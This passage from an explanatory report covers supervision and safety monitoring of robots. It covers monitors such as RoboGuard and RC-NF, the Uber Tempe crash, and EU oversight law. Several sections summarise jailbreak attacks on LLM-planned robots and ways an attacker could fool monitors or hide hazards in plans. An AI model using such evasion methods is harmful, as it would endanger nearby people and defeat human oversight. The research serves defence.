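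This operator does the task rather than supervising the robot. They can connect only when the owner lets them in, so they can't step in if something goes wrong while NEO is working by itself at another time. The owner, if at home, would have to notice the problem and stop NEO.

Human control doesn't guarantee safety either. SMARTmania reports that in an early press trial, NEO nearly fell closing a dishwasher while a person was steering it. 1X also sets limits in advance, which don't require anyone to react in time. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the robot can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, and that owners can bar it from certain rooms.

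It is hard to judge how much of the work NEO will do alone. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO can manage only the most basic tasks, such as opening a door, and probably nothing that takes longer than 30 seconds. 1X has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous, according to OODAloop.

Weave's home robot, Isaac 1, works autonomously by default and gets remote help when needed to complete a task, according to a company description quoted by Reece (2026). He argues that a home robot isn't ready unless it can work autonomously and keep the home private. Remote help makes it more likely that somebody will fix a bad fold, but strangers may then see into the home at unpredictable times.

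### What a falling count can mean

Suppose a folding robot makes 20 mistakes per load and its supervisor corrects 16 of them. A few months later, the supervisor makes only eight corrections per load. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The robot now makes ten mistakes, and the supervisor still corrects four out of five.
- The robot still makes 20 mistakes, but the supervisor is less attentive and notices only eight.
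- The robot still makes 20 mistakes and the supervisor notices as many as before, but now ignores small wrinkles and corrects only the eight worst folds.

The intervention count is the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, the company has to measure the robot's mistakes separately from the supervisor's response. Weave's data on missed grasps is useful because a grasp can fail whether or not anyone steps in. Missed grasps fell 42%, which suggests that the robot did improve, although Weave doesn't explain how it identified them.

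Kelly and colleagues had better evidence. Their expert made fewer corrections in the last round of training because the car was avoiding unsafe situations by itself, and they then tested the finished model without corrections. A company can't always leave a robot unsupervised near people, but it can have somebody watch a sample of recordings and mark every mistake, including those the supervisor let pass. The same recordings would show how long the supervisor took to step in after a mistake became visible. If that time gets longer as the number of corrections falls, the supervisor may be paying less attention.

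Ultra says that π0.6 has become better at recovering from unusual situations, so an experienced supervisor might sensibly wait longer before stepping in, to see whether the robot can free a stuck bag. But waiting would be dangerous if the arm were moving towards a colleague's hand. Companies could reduce this risk by giving supervisors separate rules for the two situations and reporting the interventions separately. In a combined total, a drop in corrected folds could hide an increase in near-collisions.

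Robots that call for help also have a threshold, the level of uncertainty that triggers a call. A developer can halve the number of calls by raising this threshold, without changing how well the robot works. A drop in calls is therefore evidence that the robot has improved only if the threshold stays the same and the company also checks the work the robot did without calling.

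## Automatic monitors that act inside the control loop

A supervisor often can't take over in time to prevent a collision, so the first response has to come from the robot. A runtime monitor is software that checks a robot's actions or state during operation and can block, correct or stop it. Some monitors compare a plan with written rules, while others look for signs that a movement is going wrong or enforce simple limits on force, speed and distance. The fastest take less than a millisecond, but speed helps only if the monitor can detect the danger and the robot can respond usefully.

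### Checking a plan against rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out.

1. A designer describes what the robot can do and writes general rules. The experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
2. The robot builds a map of the places and objects around it as it moves.
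3. A separate language model applies the rules to the map. If there is a person in one region, for example, it may forbid the robot to drive there. This model never receives the user's messages, so a jailbreak in those messages can't reach it directly.
4. The model writes the restrictions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter the construction area". Ordinary software then checks each step of the plan against them.
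5. If the plan breaks a restriction, the software replaces it with one that complies.

In simulation, RoboGuard cut the success rate of RoboPAIR attacks on a GPT-4o planner from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the planner still completed all the safe tasks. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts without RoboGuard and with none of them when RoboGuard was running.

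RoboGuard can also block plans that become harmful only later, because it rechecks them as the map grows. When an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them, RoboGuard let the robot explore at first because there were no people on the map. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard blocked the robot from approaching them.

The logical check is exact, so the weak point is the model that writes the restrictions. The model has to classify a hammer as a possible weapon, for instance. When the researchers had it write restrictions without step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. A wrong map would also produce wrong restrictions.

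A plan can pass a safety check because it omits the dangerous part. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose plan has one step, to go to the laboratory. The shortest route runs through a forbidden construction area, but RoboGuard accepts the plan because the plan lists only the destination. GARV expands each step into the full route before the check. No robot moved in the tests. In 28 designed cases, the expansion exposed all 12 hidden hazards, and the check gave the right verdict on the other 16 plans. In 14 further cases with a language-model planner, two plans contained a hazard hidden in this way. Another five produced no verdict because the planner and RoboGuard used different formats for inspection commands.

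Das and colleagues also timed RoboGuard's check, which took an average of 0.54 milliseconds for the original plans and 0.69 milliseconds for the expanded ones. These times exclude building the map, working out the route and waiting for the language model to write the restrictions. If a person walks into the room, the robot has to update the map and the restrictions before the check can account for that person.

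### Detecting a movement that is going wrong

A robot can fail while following a correct plan, for example when a plate slips. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the object it handles normally move together. The detector reduces the object's outline in the camera image to a set of points, combines these with the positions of the arm and gripper, and calculates how likely that combination is for the current task. An unlikely combination gets a high anomaly score. The alarm threshold is the average score in successful runs plus a margin, chosen so that about 95% of the scores in further successful runs fall below the threshold.

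In one test, a robot arm was about to put a ball into an open drawer when the drawer closed. Without the RC-NF monitor, the arm continued and failed. With it, the arm paused and requested a new plan, which could come from a person or a language model. When somebody moved the ball from the gripper to the table, the arm moved back towards its starting position and tried again.

RC-NF detects such anomalies within 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. The arm then needs more time to stop, return to its starting position or get a new plan.

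Other detectors read the VLA's internal state, the thousands of intermediate values it computes as it processes an image. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of these values to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind its usual progress. The calculation takes 0.026 milliseconds, but if the VLA processes a new image only every 400 milliseconds, the estimate can't update more often than that.

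The probe's calculation is fast, but its alarms can come late. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the simulated attempts, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. It also did badly when a real robot poured coffee beans. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the VLA's internal values much.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on both successful and failed attempts. It takes about 1 millisecond per step, compared with 2.34 seconds for a monitor built on a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. It was more accurate than that monitor, at 84% against 71% with successes and failures weighted equally.

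Vision-language models can in principle recognise dangers that nobody trained a small detector to find, such as a candle next to a curtain, but they can miss simple movement errors. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 one image per second and compared them with RC-NF. They measured the chance that an abnormal moment would score higher than a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. When a robot moved a book towards the wrong compartment, the three models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 and RC-NF scored 0.97. The models did much better with gripper failures, scoring 0.86 to 0.91, and newer models may do better on both.

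That experiment's rate of one check per second was a setting, so it doesn't show how long a check takes. Measured times vary with the model. Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates a robot's progress, took 0.55 seconds per check in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines two methods. One checks whether the robot's successive action predictions agree, which can catch erratic movement. The other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing, which can catch a robot that moves smoothly without getting closer to its goal.

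Checking force, speed and distance limits doesn't require understanding the task. At a control rate of 1,000 Hz, software can compare a sensor reading with a limit every millisecond. But a force limit usually acts only after contact, and a knife can cut someone with very little force. A distance sensor can stop a robot before it hits a person, but it can't detect whether the robot is bringing them the right medicine.

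| Monitor | What it can recognise | Time per check | What that time leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard's rule check | A listed step that breaks a written restriction | 0.54 to 0.69 ms | Mapping, route planning and writing the restrictions |
| Progress Probes | A task that is falling behind | 0.026 ms | The VLA's own computation |
| Hide-and-Seek | Patterns that resemble earlier failures | About 1 ms | The VLA's own computation |
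| RC-NF | Unusual movement of the robot and object | Under 100 ms | Stopping, returning to the start and replanning |
| Vision-language models | Visible progress and errors, with varying reliability | 0.55 s and 2.34 s in two tests | The wait for the next image and the robot's response |
| Force, speed and distance limits | A reading beyond a set value | 1 ms per comparison at 1,000 Hz | Sensor delay and braking |

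The times come from different computers and tests, so small differences between them mean little.

### RESCUE: whether an alarm leads to a useful response

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after an alarm by replaying the same moment with different responses, which was possible because the robots were simulated.

1. A VLA attempts a task, and the software saves the complete state of the simulator and the model every eight or ten steps.
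2. The researchers restore a saved state and let the robot carry on, repeating this several times with small random disturbances.
3. They restore the same state and run a recovery routine instead. The arm pauses, lowers and releases anything it appears to be holding, backs away and tries again.
4. They estimate how likely each response is to complete the task in the time left.
5. They calculate the cost of a third response, which is to stop, reset the scene and start again.

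The study covered 1,562 attempts and 128,340 replays. In one of the two main tests, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of 481 tasks. Only 14 of those failures had a saved state from which carrying on had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. Adding the recovery routine raised this to 34, so in the other 32 no alarm could have made recovery likely with either response. The routine could also be worse than carrying on. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the robot's movements, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by carrying on but only 41 with the routine.

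The researchers then compared stopping and starting again with never intervening. They measured cost in resets: resetting the scene costs 1, and the running time of a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. Stopping a failing attempt early saves running time, while stopping a successful one wastes a reset and requires another attempt. The two balance at this false-alarm rate:

*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*d* × *c* × (*T* − *t*)] / (Δ + *C*)

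- *p* is the share of attempts that fail, and *d* is the share of those failures that the monitor detects.
- *c* is the cost of one step, *T* is the length of a failed attempt and *t* is the step at which the alarm comes.
- Δ is the cost of a reset minus the running time saved by interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded.
- *C* is the expected cost of completing the task without a monitor.

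One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for a while. It detected 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Each detection saved an average of 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets, but each false alarm added about 1.24 resets. One false alarm therefore cancelled out the savings from about 14 detected failures. Acting on the alarms would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. As a result, acting on them took 0.08 more resets per completed task than ignoring them.

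Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0% to 3.3% in the two main tests. The real monitors did better on standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed that a monitor was better than never intervening.

This is partly because all 262 failures in the study ended when the robot ran out of time, so counting steps could separate failures from successes perfectly without predicting anything. When the researchers scored one monitor only on the early part of each attempt, its accuracy measure fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

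Monitors were more useful when failures were more common. In the tests with added noise, one detector reduced costs in three of six evaluations, with the largest saving where the robot failed 34% of the time.

The measure also leaves out broken objects and injuries. Suppose each of OpenVLA-OFT's failures caused damage equivalent to ten resets, and every alarm came in time to prevent it. By the same arithmetic, the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 50%. But an alarm at step 133 would come too late to prevent a collision at step 50, even if it correctly predicted that the task would fail.

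### Stopping distance

After an alarm, the robot keeps moving until it has responded and braked. The distance it covers is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before it starts to brake and *a* is its deceleration. For the kettle robot, moving at 0.8 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, braking alone takes 0.32 metres. The table adds the distance it covers during the delay.

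| Delay before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 1 ms, one comparison with a limit | 0.32 m |
| 100 ms, RC-NF's upper figure | 0.40 m |
| 231 ms, a simple human reaction | 0.50 m |
| 550 ms, the smaller vision-language model | 0.76 m |
| 2.34 s, the larger vision-language model | 2.19 m |
| 2.72 s, an average driver takeover | 2.50 m |

If a child steps out 1.5 metres ahead, the first four delays leave the robot enough room to stop, though few supervisors would respond as fast as a simple reaction. The smaller vision-language model also has enough time only if it receives an image immediately. With one image per second, it might wait a second before starting its check, and the robot would then need 1.56 metres to stop.

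Below about 100 milliseconds, faster detection makes little difference here. Cutting the delay from 100 milliseconds to 1 shortens the stopping distance by 8 centimetres, while doubling the robot's speed quadruples the braking distance to 1.28 metres. Driving more slowly near people therefore helps more than using a faster monitor.

If the child is also walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, they cover 0.9 metres during a 100-millisecond delay and 0.8 seconds of braking. Together with the robot's 0.40 metres, that uses up 1.3 of the 1.5 metres.

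RC-NF might not detect the child, because it tracks the robot and the objects involved in the task. A plain distance sensor would be a better choice here.

### When cutting the power is safe

Many industrial arms have spring-applied brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off, and the base stays upright because it is bolted to the floor. Even so, a hand caught under the arm may stay trapped, and a gripper that needs power to hold its load may drop it.

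A humanoid robot falls when it loses power because its motors have to keep correcting its balance. Locking the joints wouldn't prevent the fall, since a rigid body can still tip over. In a simple model with all the robot's weight one metre above its ankles, an uncorrected lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds, which is roughly how long a person takes to react.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. The machine can lose power immediately, brake under power and then switch off, or brake and keep the power on. A standing humanoid needs the third kind, but if its balance controller has failed, it may have to crouch or fall in a controlled way instead.

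The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The new version includes requirements for robots that share a workspace with people. The separate standard for self-balancing robots was still a draft in June 2026, so humanoid makers had no finished ISO standard defining a safe stop for a machine that must keep balancing.

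### False stops and attacks that cause them

A false stop may delay the task by only a few seconds if an arm is holding a cup over an empty table. It is more serious if it leaves a robot blocking a doorway during an evacuation or halts a humanoid mid-stride. Frequent false stops may also lead staff to raise the alarm threshold or switch the monitor off.

Some detectors would cause many false stops at the settings used in research. Park and colleagues let the user set a limit on the false-alarm rate and report results averaged over limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. At the 15% limit, a robot that completes 100 tasks a day could stop needlessly up to 15 times. The actual rate can also exceed the intended one. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests, a detector tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 26.5% on new data.

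An attacker may want the robot to stop. Li and colleagues list "freezing attacks" among the threats to VLAs. The printed patch froze a Franka arm in this way, so that it stayed still instead of moving the bread. A progress monitor might notice that the task had stalled, but stopping the arm would not help because it had already stopped. A better response would be to call a person and show them the camera image.

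Attackers could also target the monitor. A life-sized photograph of a person might lead the robot to add a person to its map, and RoboGuard would then keep the robot away from that spot. An attacker who knew what RC-NF treats as normal could nudge an object whenever the robot reached for it, so that the arm kept returning to the start. Statistical limits on false alarms offer little protection against these attacks, for the same reason that KnowNo's guarantee fails against an attacker.

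Requiring two different sensors to agree before the robot stops would make some of these attacks harder. A laser scanner, for instance, would measure the photograph as a flat surface. But under this rule, the robot would fail to stop for a real person whenever one sensor missed them. As a compromise, the robot could slow down when either sensor detects a person and stop fully when both do or when the distance becomes too short. It could also report repeated stops in the same place, which may indicate a faulty sensor or deliberate interference.

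### What people still decide

People choose the rules before the robot starts. RoboGuard guarantees that a plan complies with the restrictions its model has written, so the designer has to test whether those restrictions match what "do not harm anyone" should mean in a particular building, and someone has to update them when the building changes. Software may apply such rules more consistently than a tired reviewer. For example, Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands. But people still have to decide how much risk those in the building should accept.

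The alarm threshold depends on the consequences of a missed failure and of a false stop. Some badly folded shirts may be acceptable if a laundry robot avoids constant interruptions, but a robot that carries boiling water should stop more readily. The break-even formula uses figures from ordinary operating logs, so a company can calculate whether stopping and restarting saves time. It would have to add its own estimates for damage and injury.

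A monitor's response needs as much thought as the threshold that triggers it. European law requires a stop control for some systems, but such a control is of little use if nobody has worked out what the robot should do with a full kettle or a half-finished step. An engineer could specify that the robot holds on to the kettle if a person is close but puts it down if its arm is failing.

Once the robot is in a safe position, a person has time to inspect the scene and decide whether it should continue. They need to know which monitor raised the alarm and what it detected, because restarting after a false alarm is different from restarting with a child still behind the table. Repeated false alarms can make people less attentive, as approval requests do, so the company should count false stops and correct their cause.

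## The Uber crash in Tempe and blame for the human supervisor

When Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads, it relied on a person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies that the software could not. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No language model controlled the car, but the driver's job was like that of many robot supervisors. She had to watch a machine that usually worked and take over within seconds if it failed.

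The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and camera footage and the driver's phone records. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
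| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; classified as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | "Other" (an unknown object), assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to drive along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
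| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to ride along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; too late to steer round it; one-second wait begins | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Waiting | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Wait ends; sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
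| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver has taken over | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. So each time Herzberg's classification changed, the software treated her as a new object with no history of moving across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its drivers routinely saw people do this and Uber trained drivers to watch for it.

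### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could take over during that second, but she got no alert that it had begun. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

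The wait was meant to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist, because such braking can also cause crashes. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB accepted that such a wait might be technically reasonable, but concluded that the design made testing more dangerous.

Removing that one-second wait alone would probably not have prevented the collision. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, so by a rough calculation it needed about 21 metres to stop from its speed at the start of the wait. About 22 metres remained, so it could only just have stopped in time, and only if the brakes had reached full force at once. Under Uber's limits, they would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach even the permitted maximum.

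The car, a Volvo XC90, also had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber's setup switched this off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

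### What the driver was doing

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and on an earlier pass along the same road she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her since she switched the software back on 19 minutes earlier.

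The operator would probably have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. Investigators found that nothing blocked the view and that there was enough street lighting. When a police officer drove the car towards a colleague dressed similarly to Herzberg, the colleague was visible from 194 metres away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

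That estimate may be too cautious. It sets the deadline about 2.1 seconds before impact, the time the car needs to brake to a standstill. But a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed, so the true deadline may have been about a second later. The average driver takeover time of 2.72 seconds would fit within most of this range, and Uber required its drivers to keep a foot above the brake.

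The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the driver to respond. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had warned her that it was about to switch itself off, and she took control three seconds later. Uber's design therefore worked only if the driver noticed the danger herself.

### Charges and findings

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In March 2019, prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

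The NTSB divided responsibility more widely. It identified the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against inattention, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly affected by drugs. These are safety findings, not legal verdicts, and US law bars the use of the agency's accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

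### Bainbridge on watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the weakness in Uber's arrangement 35 years before the crash. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating an industrial process can add to its human operators' problems instead of removing them. Her first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises it, is that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves people the situations its designers could not automate. An operator who seldom controls the machine also gets little practice at handling them.

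*Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary that shares Bainbridge's title, quotes her on Mackworth's laboratory studies of vigilance. She concluded from them that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. People therefore can't do the basic job of monitoring for rare faults, so an automatic system has to do it.

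A road at night offers more to look at than the displays in such experiments, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. It also doesn't explain why the driver in Tempe was distracted, because she had been streaming the show since the start of the trip. The car's record on the route may be a better explanation. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research in which people were worse at detecting a system's failures when it failed rarely, and calls the inadequate monitoring that can result "automation complacency". Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial monitoring.

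More reliable software thus leads to fewer emergencies but may leave the supervisor less prepared for each one. The same problem arises with approval requests when nearly all of them are harmless. A reviewer can take time over a request, but a driver who looks away for five seconds may miss the whole emergency.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. Taking the blame protects the technology's reputation. Her two main cases are a nuclear accident and a plane crash.

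At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Somebody had also left a valve in the backup system closed after a test two days earlier, and no instrument in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

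Early headlines blamed the accident on human error. The operators did make it worse, but Elish argues that this account left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Lowering the nose would have corrected this, but the controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. When a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so it could seem that he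 had made things worse.

News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this type of aircraft because of icing, but had not yet replaced them on this plane. Elish also points to a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had found a software fault before the public heard about the accidents. Her paper shows how operators can come to be blamed in well-known accidents, but a few selected cases can't establish how often this happens.

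### Does the concept fit Tempe?

MIT Technology Review's article on Elish's work distinguishes between who deserves the blame and who gets it. The case that the driver deserved blame is strong. Uber prohibited phone use, and Arizona law prohibits watching television while driving. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which included exercises with pedestrians crossing unexpectedly. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had the information she needed in front of her and could have taken control at once by touching the brake, but she repeatedly chose to watch something else.

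Uber can be blamed even if the driver was also at fault. It knew that drivers broke its phone rule, having caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It had cameras pointing at the drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people per car to one, which removed a colleague who could have spotted Herzberg or told the driver to put the phone away. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

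Each of these decisions made the others more dangerous. With Volvo's braking off and no hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision, safety depended almost entirely on one person's attention, which Uber did little to maintain or check. Its later changes show that it could have done more. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber kept Volvo's braking on, was phasing out the one-second wait, had two operators in each car again, and used a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

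Elish wrote about the Tempe crash before the final report came out. She noted that media attention soon moved from the car to the driver, and that the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. The final report strengthened the case against both the driver and Uber. It confirmed that the driver had been streaming video, which Elish had mentioned only as a concern, and revealed how little Uber had done to supervise its drivers.

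The concept therefore fits only part of the case. The driver had some means of preventing the death, so some of the responsibility was hers. But she was the only one to face criminal punishment for a failure that Uber's decisions had made more likely and more deadly. Her guilt doesn't reduce the company's responsibility, since two parties can each be fully at fault for their own part in the same death.

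If the driver had put her phone away but daydreamed for the same five seconds, the software would have behaved identically and Herzberg would probably still have died. The driver would deserve much less blame, but the case against Uber would hardly change.

### Supervisors of robots

A person who approves a robot's plan can end up in a moral crumple zone without breaking any rule. If the robot carrying the kettle hit the child who stepped into its path, the records would show that the operator had approved a plan with no mention of a child. Treating that approval as acceptance of everything that followed would hold the operator responsible for decisions that the robot's designers had made.

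An operator who supervises several robots can miss a danger even when following instructions exactly. Suppose an operator watches ten robots on separate screens, looking at each for three seconds in turn, so each screen goes unwatched for 27 seconds at a time. If a danger is visible for four seconds before it is too late to act, the operator will miss it entirely about 77% of the time. The driver in Tempe looked down for about a third of the trip, but this operator is looking away from each robot for nine-tenths of the shift. It would be unfair for a company to blame the operator for missing a danger because there were too many screens to watch.

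### What real control requires

A supervisor has real control over an outcome only if they have enough time to respond, information that reveals the danger, the authority to intervene, and an action that will work.

| Supervisor | Time | Information | Authority | Workable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe driver | 2 to 4 seconds if watching, 0.2 after the alert | Clear view of the road | Yes | Brake |
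| Flight 447 pilots | About four minutes | Misleading warnings, no feedback on each other's controls | Yes | Lower the nose |
| Three Mile Island operators | Hours | Wrong indication of the water level | Limited, according to Elish | Restore the cooling water |
| Approver of the kettle plan | As long as needed beforehand, very little afterwards | The plan, but not the child | To accept or reject the plan | None after approval without a stop control |
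| Operator of ten robots | Often a few seconds | One robot at a time | Usually | Stop the robot, if they see the danger |

The table doesn't show whether anyone could stay attentive enough for a whole shift. After the crash, Uber limited drivers to four hours per shift, with a required break after two. Two hours is still four times the half-hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit for effective watching, which is one reason to add automatic monitoring and a second person instead of relying on breaks.

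Logs can show whether a supervisor had control in a particular case. For a robot, they would need to record:

- when the sensors first detected the hazard, and when it first appeared on the supervisor's screen;
- what else the screen showed at that moment, including alerts from other robots;
- when the supervisor responded, and when the robot began to obey;
- which automatic protections were active, and who had switched off the others.

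In Tempe, records like these made it possible to separate the driver's failure from the car's. The tablet data contradicted her account, and the software's data showed that the software had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but gave no warning until the last fifth of a second before impact.

Logs from one accident can't show whether another person would have done better. A company could test this by showing the same recording to trained operators who don't know what is coming. If only three of 20 stop the robot in time, it would be unfair to treat the original operator's failure as negligence. The test should come in the middle of a long, uneventful session, because people who expect an emergency will respond faster than they would at work.

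Records can also worsen the imbalance in blame. A camera on the operator records every glance at a phone, but nothing comparable records the meeting where managers decide to halve the number of operators. A fair record would include staffing decisions, changes to safety settings and the dates when managers reviewed the recordings. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft European standard that covers both logging and human oversight, so the two may increasingly be handled together.

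## European law on human oversight of machines

Two European Union (EU) laws cover who must oversee a robot and what that person must be able to do. The AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets safety requirements for machines, including rules for supervising mobile machines remotely. In July 2026 the EU moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a factory or warehouse robot will mainly have to satisfy the Machinery Regulation.

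### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the rules on human oversight. This summary follows the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version that includes the 2026 amendments. The provider (the developer) of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It can consist of features the provider builds in, measures the deployer (the organisation using the system) carries out, or both.

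The people who oversee the system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
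- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These rules do not generally require a person to approve each action. A robot could unload a dishwasher without approval for each step if a trained person, described as "on the loop", could follow what it was doing and stop it safely. A provider might still require approval before particular actions, such as handing over medicine, if the risk justified it.

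A stop control is harder to provide for a robot than for a chatbot, which does no further harm once its software halts. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, warns of stop controls that end the program but leave the system in an unsafe state. It recommends defining a safe state and testing the system's transition to it. A humanoid may need to keep its motors on in that state.

### Two people for one identification

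Article 14 does require human confirmation before a deployer acts on a match from remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent, trained and authorised people must separately verify and confirm the match.

The requirement exists because a wrong match can do harm, according to recital 73, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

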